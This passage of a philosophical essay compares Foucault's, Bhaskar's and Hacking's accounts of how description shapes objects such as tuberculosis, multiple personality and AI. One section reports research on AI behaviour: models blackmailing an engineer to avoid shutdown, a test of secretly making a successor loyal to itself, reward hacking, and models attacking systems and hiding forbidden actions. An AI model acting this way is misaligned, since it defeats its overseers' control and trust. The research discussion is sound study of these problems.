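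Later tests make the difference clearer. In 2003 Albert Zink and colleagues reported finding DNA from tuberculosis bacteria in samples from 25 of 85 Egyptian mummies. They did laboratory work on every sample, so if that work had given the mummies their tuberculosis, we would need some other reason why most samples tested negative. The obvious reason is that some of these people had carried the bacteria and left detectable traces, while others had not.

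### Things and our knowledge of them

Critical realism, a philosophy Roy Bhaskar founded in the 1970s, offers a general argument for the realist reading. In an interview with Buch-Hansen (2005), Bhaskar said he had started by reflecting on what natural scientists do. His argument is mainly about experiments.

Bhaskar argued that experiments make sense only if things have powers of their own. A coin and a feather fall side by side in a tube with the air pumped out, but almost never do outside it. Physicists still use the law they tested in the tube to explain how objects fall everywhere, including a feather drifting in the wind. If a law of nature were only a regular sequence of events, the experimenters would have created this law by pumping out the air, and it would lapse when they let the air back in. Bhaskar thought this absurd. He concluded that the law must describe something bodies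 tend to do even when other forces hide it or nobody is watching.

Bhaskar called such things the intransitive objects of knowledge. He called the theories, concepts and instruments that scientists inherit and alter the transitive objects. His term for reducing what exists to what people know about it was the "epistemic fallacy", and a realist would accuse Latour of committing it.

One of Bhaskar's examples is the specific gravity of mercury. TRANSCEND's *On the Intransitive Objects of the Social (or Human) Sciences* doubts whether this could keep its identity once we subtract everything that gives the concept its meaning. There is something in this, since specific gravity is a comparison that people set up:

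specific gravity of mercury = density of mercury / density of water ≈ 13.6

The number depends on a convention, since chemists could have compared mercury with olive oil and got a different result. But iron, at about 7.9 on the same scale, floats on mercury and sinks in water whichever liquid is the standard. Realists therefore need to claim only that the same thing can be described in several ways, some of which may be wrong, and not that nature comes already divided into our quantities.

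Critical realists also accept much of what Foucault wrote about knowledge. *Realism and Social Science* warns against supporters who expect realism to guarantee true knowledge, because if the world is independent of what we think about it, we can always be mistaken. Critical realists call themselves relativists about knowledge, meaning that people always produce it in particular historical circumstances. Al-Amoudi complains that they tend to forget this. In another paper, on whether Foucault's work is compatible with critical realism, Al-Amoudi hopes for more dialogue between the two schools.

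Bhaskar and Laclau once debated their views at the University of Essex, and on paper their distinctions look alike. Each separates something that does not depend on us from something that does. They divide them in different places:

| | Laclau and Mouffe | Bhaskar |
|---|---|---|
| Do things exist if nobody describes them? | yes | yes |
| Do our classifications have a history? | yes | yes |
| Do things have powers and structures of their own? | no, only existence | yes |
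| Can a theory that everyone accepts be false? | only by the standards of another discourse | yes |

The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about what things are like when nobody describes them, rather than whether they exist. In some debates over the "reality" of madness or disease, both sides missed this because each could truthfully say it believed in an external world.

### How a word can outlast a mistaken description

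A constitutive reader may still object that realists can only get at a thing through somebody's description. If doctors in 1700, 1820 and 1900 all described a disease differently, it is hard to say what makes it the same disease. The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an answer in the 1970s, now called the causal theory of reference.

Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Someone names a person or thing, others pick up the name from them, and it goes on referring to the same person or thing even if everyone comes to believe falsehoods about it. On the older view, a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Kripke's counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that he had stolen the proof from an unknown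 man called Schmidt. On the older view, when these people said "Gödel", they would have been talking about Schmidt. It seems clear that they would have been talking about Gödel and saying something false.

Putnam made a similar argument about substances. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up. In 1750 nobody knew that water is H₂O. Putnam argued that an English speaker who visited the planet that year and called the liquid water would still have been wrong, although no one alive could have corrected him. This is because people were using the word for the stuff in their own rivers and wells, and for anything else with the same underlying nature, whatever that turned out to be.

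If the causal theory of reference is right, doctors could talk about tuberculosis while badly misunderstanding it. René Laennec, who died of the disease in 1826, doubted that it was contagious. On this theory, he was wrong about the same illness that Koch later explained. On a strict constitutive reading of Foucault, Laennec and Koch were talking about different objects, so it is difficult to say that Koch corrected a mistake.

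The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought Putnam had oversimplified the history. For chemists in 1750, being liquid was part of being water, and they counted ice and steam as different substances. "H₂O" covers all three. So chemists changed what the word "water" referred to as they learned more about it.

A related difficulty concerns how a chain begins. A doctor who points at a coughing patient and introduces the word "consumption" might be naming the cough, the weight loss, the ulcers in the lungs or their cause. Pointing does not decide between them, because all four are present in the patient's body. The kind of thing that doctors of the time are prepared to look for determines which one the word names, and this is close to what Foucault meant by a statement's referential. Constitutive readers are right to insist on this, but a discourse can determine which of several things a word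 picks out without producing the things themselves.

### Monomania and tuberculosis compared

Both readings can be tried on homicidal monomania and tuberculosis, two objects that the same generation of French doctors worked on. Homicidal monomania disappeared along with the ways of speaking that formed it, while tuberculosis remained after several ways of speaking about it had disappeared.

For centuries doctors had spoken of consumption, a wasting of the body, and of scrofula, a swelling of the neck that French and English kings claimed to cure by touch. Laennec argued in 1819 that small nodules called tubercles were the mark of one disease, wherever in the body they appeared. Rudolf Virchow, the most influential pathologist of the next generation, again treated it as more than one disease. In 1865 Jean-Antoine Villemin gave rabbits the disease by inoculating them with diseased tissue, and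 in 1882 Koch identified the bacillus that causes it. Doctors now defined the disease by its cause, so a person with no symptoms could be infected, and most scrofula turned out to be tuberculosis of the lymph nodes.

The constitutive reading captures much of this. A wasting body, a nodule found after death and an infection are different things to look for, and they bring different people under a doctor's care. Some patients with "consumption" must have had lung cancer or lung disease caused by stone dust. An archaeologist could trace the successive objects through hospitals, autopsies and laboratories without assuming that everyone had been approaching Koch's answer.

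Yet something besides the word connected these objects. The bacteria infected people whether they thought of the disease as a wasting, a punishment or an inherited weakness. Since the 1940s doctors have been able to kill the bacteria with drugs, whatever the patient believes. Laclau and Mouffe can say that only the being of the disease changed, and not its existence. But a bare existence has no power to infect anybody or to respond to one drug and not another. To explain why the illness persisted through so many changes of discourse, they would have to accept that it has powers that don't come from discourse, which would mean agreeing with Bhaskar.

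The realist can explain less about monomania. Suppose that Esquirol and his colleagues had introduced the term by pointing to killers such as Henriette Cornier and John Howison. On the causal theory, it would refer to whatever condition these people shared, even if Esquirol had misdescribed it. But they may have shared nothing except an act that baffled the court. Cornier might have had one disorder, Howison another and a third killer none. In that case there was no single condition for the term to refer to, which would explain why doctors never found one. But to explain why they began looking when they did, we still need the relations Foucault describes between judges, doctors, prisons and hospitals.

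Foucault treated the two cases differently. He called homicidal monomania an entirely fictitious entity, but wrote that doctors had isolated tuberculosis. On the constitutive reading, both were objects in their time, and we can add only that present-day doctors accept tuberculosis and reject monomania. That is correct, but it leaves out their reasons. Doctors can culture the tuberculosis bacillus, infect an animal with it and find its DNA in people who died before anyone knew the bacillus existed, while nobody could do anything comparable for monomania.

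Neither reading explains both histories on its own, but the realist reading is better, at least for diseases like tuberculosis. A realist can accept Foucault's whole account of how doctors, judges and institutions formed an object, and still ask whether an illness existed apart from the discourse. A constitutive reader who wants to explain the persistence of tuberculosis has to give up the claim that things owe everything except their existence to discourse.

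Cases like Cornier's are harder for it than the bacillus is. Bacteria multiply in the lungs of people who have never heard of them, and a diagnosis doesn't change how they multiply. But a person diagnosed with monomania can hear what her doctors say, and may come to see her own impulses differently as a result.

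## Whether describing a thing changes it

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) spent more than twenty years studying what happens when experts classify people and the people respond. He thought that some objects exist partly because somebody described them, and that further description keeps changing them. His view falls between the constitutive reading, on which nothing is an object outside discourse, and the realist reading, on which things have powers of their own. In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2006) credited Foucault with teaching him to think this way. The American philosopher Arnold Davidson took a similar view from Foucault's work on sexuality. AI might be another such object, because people have described it for decades and engineers now build it partly out of what people have written.

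### The growth of multiple personality

Hacking used the phrase "making up people" to mean that a new classification can create a new way to be a person, one that people recognise in themselves and live by. He used "looping effect" for what often happens next, when people change because experts have classified them and the experts then have to revise the classification.

Ian Hacking's first example was multiple personality, a diagnosis for someone who seems to have several personalities that take turns to act. For a long time doctors rarely saw it. In a 1992 review on the London Review of Books' *Ian Hacking* page, he mentions a few French cases after 1875 and a few American ones after 1900. Another reviewer for the magazine, who studied psychology in the 1970s, remembered a textbook that put the rate at one in a million.

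Hacking's book *Rewriting the Soul* (1995) gives later figures. In 1972 psychiatrists knew of fewer than a dozen cases of multiple personality from the previous fifty years. The American Psychiatric Association made it an official diagnosis in 1980, and by one estimate 6,000 patients had received it by 1986. Some experts came to teach that 5% of the population had the disorder. Among the roughly 250 million people in the United States in 1990, a rate of one in a million would have meant 250 patients, and 5% would have meant 12.5 million. Both rates are rough, but the gap between them shows how far expert opinion had moved.

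Hacking's essay *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, describes how this happened. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis in some sensational cases. More unhappy people then came to them with the same symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to their picture of the disorder, and therapists began to encourage more personalities to emerge. Psychiatrists also looked for a cause and settled on sexual abuse in childhood, which patients had supposedly forgotten. Patients who knew of this theory then recovered memories of abuse. Television talk shows spread the theory to the wider public. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with multiple personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people did, but he went to one five years later.

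The diagnosis and the patients have since changed again. Psychiatrists renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder" and stopped expecting patients to have many separate personalities, and patients no longer have them.

Hacking divided the process into five elements: the classification, the people classified, the institutions, the experts, and their knowledge, including what the public picks up. Most of these have counterparts in Foucault's account of psychiatry, with its authorities, settings and grids. But Foucault's 1969 book gives the mad themselves a very small role, while in Hacking's account the people classified can take up a diagnosis, exaggerate it or fight it. For example, psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness from the time of Krafft-Ebing, and gay people later took back control of how others classified them.

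Diagnoses may have increased because doctors became better at noticing an old illness, without any change in the patients. But Times Higher Education's *Tossed in an acronym salad*, a review of Hacking's book, notes that the growth was especially marked in the United States. If the illness had always existed everywhere, we would expect competent psychiatrists in other countries to have found it about as often. Better detection also doesn't easily explain why the typical patient went from two or three personalities to 17, though a believer in the illness could say that therapists had learned to look for longer.

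### What exactly came into existence

Hacking separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955, since nobody thought of themselves in this way or dealt with their family, employer and friends on that basis, but by 1985 some people did. Believers in the disorder and sceptics can both accept the second claim, but they reject the first. Believers think doctors in 1955 missed the cases, and sceptics think there were no real cases in 1985 either.

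In his earliest essay on the subject, which Stewart quotes in teaching material, Hacking made the bolder claim that doctors invented multiple personality around 1875 and that there were no multiples before then. He still believed something like this in 2006, but he was tired of arguing about it and based his argument on the second claim.

The case of autism shows how the two claims differ. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943, and Hacking thought it absurd to say that no child had been autistic before. He also thought there were adults before 1950 whom doctors would now call high-functioning autistic people, but they could not have thought of themselves that way. Doctors first had to diagnose children as autistic, and some of these children had to grow up and learn to manage socially. Other adults who had never been diagnosed could then recognize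 similar difficulties in themselves, and the class of high-functioning autistic people grew.

Researchers may one day find a rare set of genetic anomalies behind most cases of autism. Hacking called such an anomaly a fixed target, but he denied that it would be the same thing as autism, because the disability and the experience of living with it have changed so much in sixty years. A realist can agree with nearly all of this. The anomaly would resemble the tuberculosis bacillus, which existed before anyone described it, while a person's life with the diagnosis depends on doctors, schools and other people.

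Davidson made a related argument about sexual perversion in *The Emergence of Sexuality* (2001). Nineteenth-century doctors looked for perversion in the sexual organs and then in the brain. From about 1870 they described it as a disorder of the sexual instinct, which need not leave any visible damage. Krafft-Ebing therefore told doctors to examine a person's whole personality and motives before deciding whether an act came from illness or from vice. Davidson concluded that nobody could be a pervert until doctors reasoned in this way, even though people had performed the same acts for centuries. His argument supports the idea of making up people more than the looping effect, since he says much less about how patients changed the diagnosis.

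### Bacteria, dogs and a change of mind

In the 1990s Hacking used looping to distinguish the human sciences from the natural sciences. He argued that people respond to what others call them, whereas quarks do not. He called classes of people "interactive kinds" and classes like quarks "indifferent kinds".

The philosopher Rachel Cooper objected in 2004 that this does not prevent classes of people from being natural kinds, classes that scientists find rather than make. Other things also change because of what people do after classifying them, and it is not clear why a change that happens through somebody's ideas should count differently. For example, after doctors identified tuberculosis, they gave patients drugs. Some bacteria survived and multiplied, and doctors then had to define a new class, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. In 2010 Muhammad Ali Khalidi made a similar point about domestic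 dogs. People bred dogs to fit their idea of a dog, then formed new ideas of what dogs were from the animals that resulted.

Hacking could reply that a patient responds to the diagnosis itself, while a bacterium responds only to the drug. This difference is real, but it doesn't separate people from everything else. A small child with severe autism may not understand the word at all, yet change a great deal because the diagnosis got her into a special school. Hacking included institutions among his five elements partly because names don't affect people by themselves.

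By 2006 Hacking had given up the distinction between human kinds and natural kinds. He told the British Academy that there is "no clear and distinct class of human kinds", and no such class of natural kinds either. He still used the looping effect to describe particular cases, but expected no two cases to be alike. So the fact that a computer program is not a person doesn't settle whether describing it can change it. We have to look at how the description would reach the program and what effect it would have.

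### Text about AI as training material

Descriptions reach a language model directly, because developers train it to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. That collection includes science fiction, news stories and research papers on how AI might deceive people or escape their control. Later somebody tells the model that it is an AI assistant and asks it to act. If most of the AI systems in that collection behaved badly, the model may do the same.

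*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warned that "AI doom" text could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It describes a model that learned facts about a hypothetical assistant and could then act as that assistant without having seen examples of the behaviour. It also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which models trained on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) then did more of it. The paper suggests filtering out "AI doom" text, though this might make models less capable.

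Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion fragments of text. This is small by current standards. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most of the text about AI with a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the collection. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents (research papers, news articles, stories and film plots) that made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed an AI in a difficult position doing the wrong thing, and the other's showed it doing the right thing.

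They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Another AI model had written this question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of how AI might escape human control. So the test, like the training text, came out of public discussion about AI. Tice and colleagues wrote matching documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The models chose the wrong action at these rates:

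| Text the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the wrong action half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first column both describe models with hardly any preference. The documents about badly behaved AI did not change the results on the textbook questions. This is weak evidence that negative stories about AI make it behave worse. The filtering results are stronger, but the filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so we cannot tell which kind of text mattered.

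The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions with no matching document in the training data. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the wrong action and decides against it. Removing all mention of the danger would therefore have removed some of the useful material too. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did less well because its training data contained few such decisions.

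Commercial models go through further training before anybody uses them, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text then chose wrongly 34% of the time, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI 9%. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned a clear representation of bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to correct. This result does not fit a simple account in which models become what people fear.

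Adding about 500 million text fragments (tokens) from the good documents in the last 1% of basic training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. After the further training, the error rate was 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with the documents spread throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues had only enough computing power to train each version once, however, and choosing between two written answers is very different from what an AI agent does when it has tools and hours to work. They also found that the good documents did not protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly unsafe material.

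### Stories about a better AI

Anthropic has tried the same idea on its own models. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed Claude's blackmail to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared it to act on its own with tools. They concluded that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

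Kutasov and colleagues then used a language model to write a different kind of story, in which an AI acts in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. None of these stories was about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Some described the AI's inner life, such as how it handles self-criticism or sets limits with a demanding person. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

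Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with temptations similar to those it was tested on, then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted them. Its average rate of bad behaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice did as well as the best version of the first method, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice conversations also improved Claude's results in a broader audit, whereas training on the temptations did little for behaviour outside the test.

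These experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not know why the stories work. The descriptions of good mental health may be what helps, or any stories about a kind AI might have the same effect. Another finding is relevant to the comparison with people. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. They had learned the description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

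Jack Lindsey, who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, is more cautious. In December he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov's results partly support him, since the scenarios closest to the test produced only a narrow improvement. The effects of the stories and the advice carried over further, but so far mainly to other tests. These results are good evidence that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can give a model a dependable character.

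### How far the comparison with people holds

In the second half of Hacking's loop, the changed people force experts to revise the classification. Something similar happens with AI. Researchers found that models would blackmail people, wrote about it, and made the rate of blackmail a standard way to compare models. Developers then changed their training. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose basic training finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the scenario could not have been part of that training. This precaution makes sense only if what people write about one model can affect the next. But neither study follows the loop through several generations of models, so nobody knows whether it grows stronger, dies out or is obscured by the other changes developers make.

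A patient with multiple personality could join a support group, go on television or leave for another doctor. Hacking mentions a doctor in Ontario who would ask such patients for their health insurance card and insist on treating only the person named on it. A model cannot choose what it reads in training, and its developers can add, remove or rewrite the text beforehand. In this respect models are more like Khalidi's dogs, which breeders select to fit a standard. But a language model, unlike a dog, learns from the sentences that describe it. AI is therefore an unusual case of looping. Hacking's claim about ways to be a person fits it badly, because that claim concerns how people experience themselves and Tice and Kutasov measured only what models did.

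### Promises that raise money

Talk about AI can also change AI by persuading people to build it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the promise of AGI works this way. Ordinary hype about a technology lasts until investors see whether it sells. With "deep hype", the promise is a transformed civilisation at some future point, which hardly anyone can check now, so money and attention keep coming.

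Uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters, since nobody has to agree on what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or what it would be worth. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, promoters fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that borrow the authority of science, so people do not recognise them as fiction. A vaguely defined product is also easier to rescue after it fails than a narrowly defined one such as insulin, because its promoter can rename it or promise something else, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman did when he called AGI a fuzzy thing and announced its era at the same briefing.

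Such promises suit venture capital because its investors fund companies with no profits yet, in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up while experts still disagreed about whether AGI was possible. Warnings can also attract investment, because an investor who believes that humanity's survival depends on who builds AGI can regard a very risky bet as a duty.

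This is a theoretical argument, based on what AGI's leading promoters have said and written. Belsunces Gonçalves did not measure how much money the talk attracted, and investors had other reasons to put money in, such as a product that people were already using. The paper also treats the promises about AGI as impossible to check, which is less true than it was in 2025. There is still no agreed test for AGI, but when a model's score on an unfamiliar test rises from under 1% to most of the marks within a year, its makers have delivered at least part of what they promised.

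A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, but only within physical limits. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers later coordinated their research to keep to that rate, which helped make the prediction come true. But the rate slowed as components approached the size of a few atoms, and no plan could change that. Funding a technology can also fail to produce it. Investors gave the American company Theranos more than $700 million for a machine to run many tests on a drop of blood, and it never worked as promised.

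### Influence and creation

One way to test whether discourse creates AI is to imagine that everyone forgot a description after it had had its effect, and to ask what would remain.

If everyone had forgotten the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, no machine could have counted as AGI under it, whatever the machine could do, because that status existed only while people recognised it. A patient who forgot the idea of multiple personality might still be deeply unhappy, but she could no longer live as a "multiple" if her doctors and friends had forgotten it too. But if all the stories about AI vanished the day after a model was trained, the model would still behave the same way, because training had already changed its parameters. The data centres that investors paid for would also keep running. Text and money cause the model and the data centres in the way that breeders cause a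 breed. A realist can readily accept this kind of causation, so it doesn't support the constitutive reading.

Describing an object that does not exist yet can still matter. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but talk that attracts investment may make it more likely that somebody will, and the text it learns from may make a catastrophe more or less likely if they do. The best evidence so far is that good examples lower the rate of bad choices in small models much more than bad examples raise it. Publishing a forecast about AI may change the outcome, unlike publishing a forecast of an asteroid's path, though nobody has measured by how much.

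## Whether the rules of a discourse can explain anything

We can trace how training text changes a language model's parameters and how promises persuade investors to pay for data centres. It is harder to trace how Foucault's rules of formation have their effect. He thought they accounted for why people in a field say certain things and not others, although nobody in the field need have learned the rules or agreed to them. In *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics* (1982), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow argued that he had left himself no way to explain how rules could do this. Foucault discussed the book with them and wrote an afterword for it.

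### What a rule would have to be

Suppose a historian notices that eighteenth-century naturalists nearly always described a plant by the form, number, arrangement and size of its parts. The historian can call this a rule in the sense that the descriptions fit it, but such a rule only summarizes what the naturalists wrote. It doesn't explain why they wrote that way, just as an accurate timetable compiled by watching trains pass doesn't explain why they run when they do.

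Foucault wanted his rules to do more. He wrote that a system of formation "lays down what must be related" before people can use a given concept, and that even the most banal statement puts a whole set of rules into operation. In 1968 he had gone further and said the analyst should show why a statement "could not have been other than it was". Dreyfus and Rabinow think that by 1969 he was trying to explain only which types of statement could occur. Even so, the rules still had to have some effect on what people said, and Dreyfus and Rabinow considered what could give them one:

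| What a rule might be | How it would limit what people say | Why Foucault could not use it |
|---|---|---|
| a cause, such as economic pressure | it pushes speakers in one direction | he denied that institutions or the economy force themselves on discourse |
| an instruction that speakers follow | they have it in mind and obey it | he denied that the rules are in speakers' minds |
| a formal structure | the human brain contains it | his rules change over time, while the brain's workings stay the same |
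| a background of everyday skills and purposes | only some remarks make sense against it | he wanted to explain discourse without relying on what it means to speakers |

Dreyfus and Rabinow argue that even the rules in a grammar book have no power of their own, though grammar seems to be a case where rules explain what people say. English speakers pick up its rules by growing up among other speakers. Most could not state these rules, but the rules still limit what they say, because people who ignore them will not be understood. The linguist Noam Chomsky would trace this effect to the brain, while Ludwig Wittgenstein and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger would trace it to the habits of a community. Foucault could not appeal to the brain, and because he insisted that discourse was autonomous, he could not appeal to habits outside it either. He was left treating the regularities an observer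 finds in discourse as their own cause, or in Dreyfus and Rabinow's phrase, "regularities which regulate themselves".

They thought Foucault should have only described discourses. His accounts of how people studied labour, language and living things had convinced them that what people did was regularly related to what counted as an object. For the natural sciences, they preferred Thomas Kuhn's explanation that scientists learn from a model piece of research. Scientists can see that a new problem resembles the model without being able to say how, so the model restricts their work without any hidden rule. But they acknowledged that Foucault could reply that the human sciences have no model that everyone accepts.

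### Rules that people follow without stating them

In *Keeping It Implicit*, Tiisala (2015) argues that Dreyfus and Rabinow overlooked another possibility, that a rule can be a norm that exists only in what people do and still affects what they do. English speakers, for example, say "a big red bus" and hear "a red big bus" as a mistake. Few of them have been taught a rule about adjective order, and English speakers used this order before any grammarian wrote the rule down.

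An argument that goes back to Kant shows that people must be able to follow some norms without having them stated as rules. To apply a stated rule, we have to judge whether a case falls under it. A hospital might tell its staff to admit dangerous patients, but they then have to decide who is dangerous. A written definition of danger would help, but they would have to decide how to apply that too. If every such decision needed another stated rule, nobody could ever begin. At some point people must know how to apply a rule without consulting another, because they have been trained in a practice.

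Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Tiisala describes two mistakes that this argument helps us avoid. One is to think that every norm exists as a stated rule, which leads to the endless series. The other is to think that a norm is only a regularity in behaviour. Nobody could then break a norm, since a person who said "a red big bus" would only make the pattern a little less regular. Tiisala argues that Dreyfus and Rabinow forced Foucault to choose between these two mistakes.

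Tiisala also compares an unpublished draft of Foucault's 1969 book with the published version. In the draft, Foucault described savoir as a network of assertions that determine which scientific statements are possible. In the published version, he wrote that the rules "are never given in a formulation". Tiisala concludes that Foucault had stopped thinking of the rules as hidden sentences and had come to see them as a kind of know-how.

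According to Tiisala, Foucault regarded all social practices as discursive in the broad sense that people use concepts in them. A guard who locks up a patient as dangerous uses the concept of danger even if he says nothing. Tiisala therefore argues that the critics misread Foucault when they thought he had cut discourse off from social practice by giving it the leading role. Giving discourse priority in this sense means little more than that people act on what they believe.

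Dreyfus and Rabinow also took Foucault to be looking for the foundations of human knowledge. Dreyfus was interested in that question, and had long argued that people have practical skills before they have concepts. But Foucault said in 1967 that he was trying to diagnose the present. He took for granted that people use concepts, and asked which ones they used and under what norms. If Tiisala is right, the critics blamed Foucault for abandoning an approach that he and Dreyfus shared.

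This reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence, since the order of adjectives shows that a rule can be unstated and still effective. But the norm has its effect through people, such as parents who correct a child or editors who change a sentence. Dreyfus and Rabinow had said that social practices have the power. Tiisala agrees, and defends the rules by arguing that Foucault thought so too. The book gives him some support, since Foucault wrote there of "the regularity of a practice" and said that the rules are caught up in the things they connect. But Foucault wrote little about how people learned the rules or what happened to those who broke them, and Tiisala grants that Foucault never argued properly for this view.

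The argument from Kant also doesn't show that a historian has found the right norms. We can test the rule about adjectives by saying "a red big bus" and watching how people react. Testing a rule of eighteenth-century natural history in the same way would require records of naturalists who rejected or misunderstood a description because it broke the rule. Norms also explain less than Foucault hoped in 1968, since the rule about adjectives explains why "a red big bus" sounds wrong but not why the speaker mentioned a bus.

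### Discourse and the rest of society

In 1970 Lecourt complained that Foucault could not connect discourse with the rest of society. His complaint is partly about what makes the rules change. Foucault had said that discursive practices engage with other practices, such as economic ones, but according to Lecourt he had shown only where they should connect, not how. For example, Foucault introduced the economic reasons for the doctor's new status as something "we also know" and did not explain them. Elsewhere he listed institutions, economic processes, techniques and norms without saying which of them determined the others.

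Lecourt, a Marxist, held that the economy was decisive in the end and that the book lacked a class point of view. His example was the step from Ricardo to Marx. Foucault thought the rules that formed Marx's concept of surplus value were already at work in Ricardo, though in Marx the concept also belonged to a new discursive practice. Lecourt argued that this new practice became possible because Marx took the side of the workers when the class struggle was out in the open, whereas Ricardo had treated the conflict between wages and profits as a law of nature. On this view, an archaeologist who leaves out class can record the change but can't explain it.

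Foucault had tried to deal with the connection in a chapter on comparison, which returns to the rise of clinical medicine around 1800. He proposed to ask how politics helped to make medical discourse possible. Politics opened up new places for doctors to look, such as the conscript armies, and gave them an almost exclusive right to speak about illness. It also gave them work such as judging individuals and advising administrators. A historian might instead say that doctors' new idea of organs working together mirrored a society whose members were discovering how much they depended on one another. Another might look for causes, and say that early industrial employers needed healthy workers, so the state took an interest in disease and doctors' interests shifted too.

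He thought the influence also ran the other way. When doctors connected the hospital with the laboratory, the way the hospital was run and the hospital doctor's job had to change. He called the field of statements "autonomous (although dependent)", since discourse did not simply follow society. Criminal law, poor relief and the demand for labour kept changing throughout the nineteenth century, but psychiatrists, according to Foucault, went on relating them to one another in the same way.

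These passages answer the complaint that Foucault left society out. But they don't explain how much politics contributed to the new medicine, or why the change came in 1800 rather than 1750, and Lecourt was right about that. Lecourt had much the same problem, though, since he admitted that the Marxist picture of ideas built on an economic base was still only a description, and that somebody would have to work out the mechanism.

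In particular cases, we can sometimes explain more by combining Lecourt's approach with Foucault's. We can trace the profit test for AGI in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to an economic interest, as Lecourt would want, but we still need the kind of relation Foucault described to explain the test's use as a measure of intelligence.

### Looking for a shared problem

Archaeology depends less on rules if it starts from contradictions, as Krarup advises. The analyst looks for a problem that people in a discourse keep returning to but cannot solve with the means they have.

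His main example comes from *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault's history of the prison. The ancient world had to let a crowd see a small number of objects, while the designers of modern prisons, schools and factories had to let a few people watch a crowd. The Panopticon, a prison in which one guard in a central tower can see into every cell, was one solution. The same general problem of discipline produced open disputes, such as the one in the first half of the nineteenth century over whether to pay prisoners for forced labour. Wages seemed necessary to turn prisoners into moral persons but also seemed to contradict the idea of punishment.

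Krarup also uses this example against the view of Dreyfus and Rabinow that archaeology failed and that Foucault moved on to another method. He finds the same way of analysing problems in Foucault's work of 1961, 1969, 1975 and 1984. Foucault partly agreed with Dreyfus and Rabinow, however. He accepted in discussion with them that he had perhaps been too open to the vocabulary of structuralism, the movement that explained human activity by formal systems. Even so, he may have kept using a method that had faults.

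A problem makes it easier to understand how a discourse can limit what people say, because people trying to solve it have a reason to ignore remarks that don't help. Krarup also thinks the method suits present-day societies, and has written on the European Union's financial markets.

In the debate on superintelligence, the problem might be how people can benefit from a machine that is more capable than they are and still decide what it does. The more capable the machine is, the more useful it could be and the harder it may be to control. This would explain why one person wants to build it early, another wants to ban it, and Altman and Brockman want to build it and limit it. Krarup, however, expects such a problem to go unstated, so that only a comparison of many texts can reveal it. I. J. Good stated this one openly in 1965, when he made his promise depend on the machine being docile, so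 an archaeologist adds very little by finding it.

### Two analysts and one set of documents

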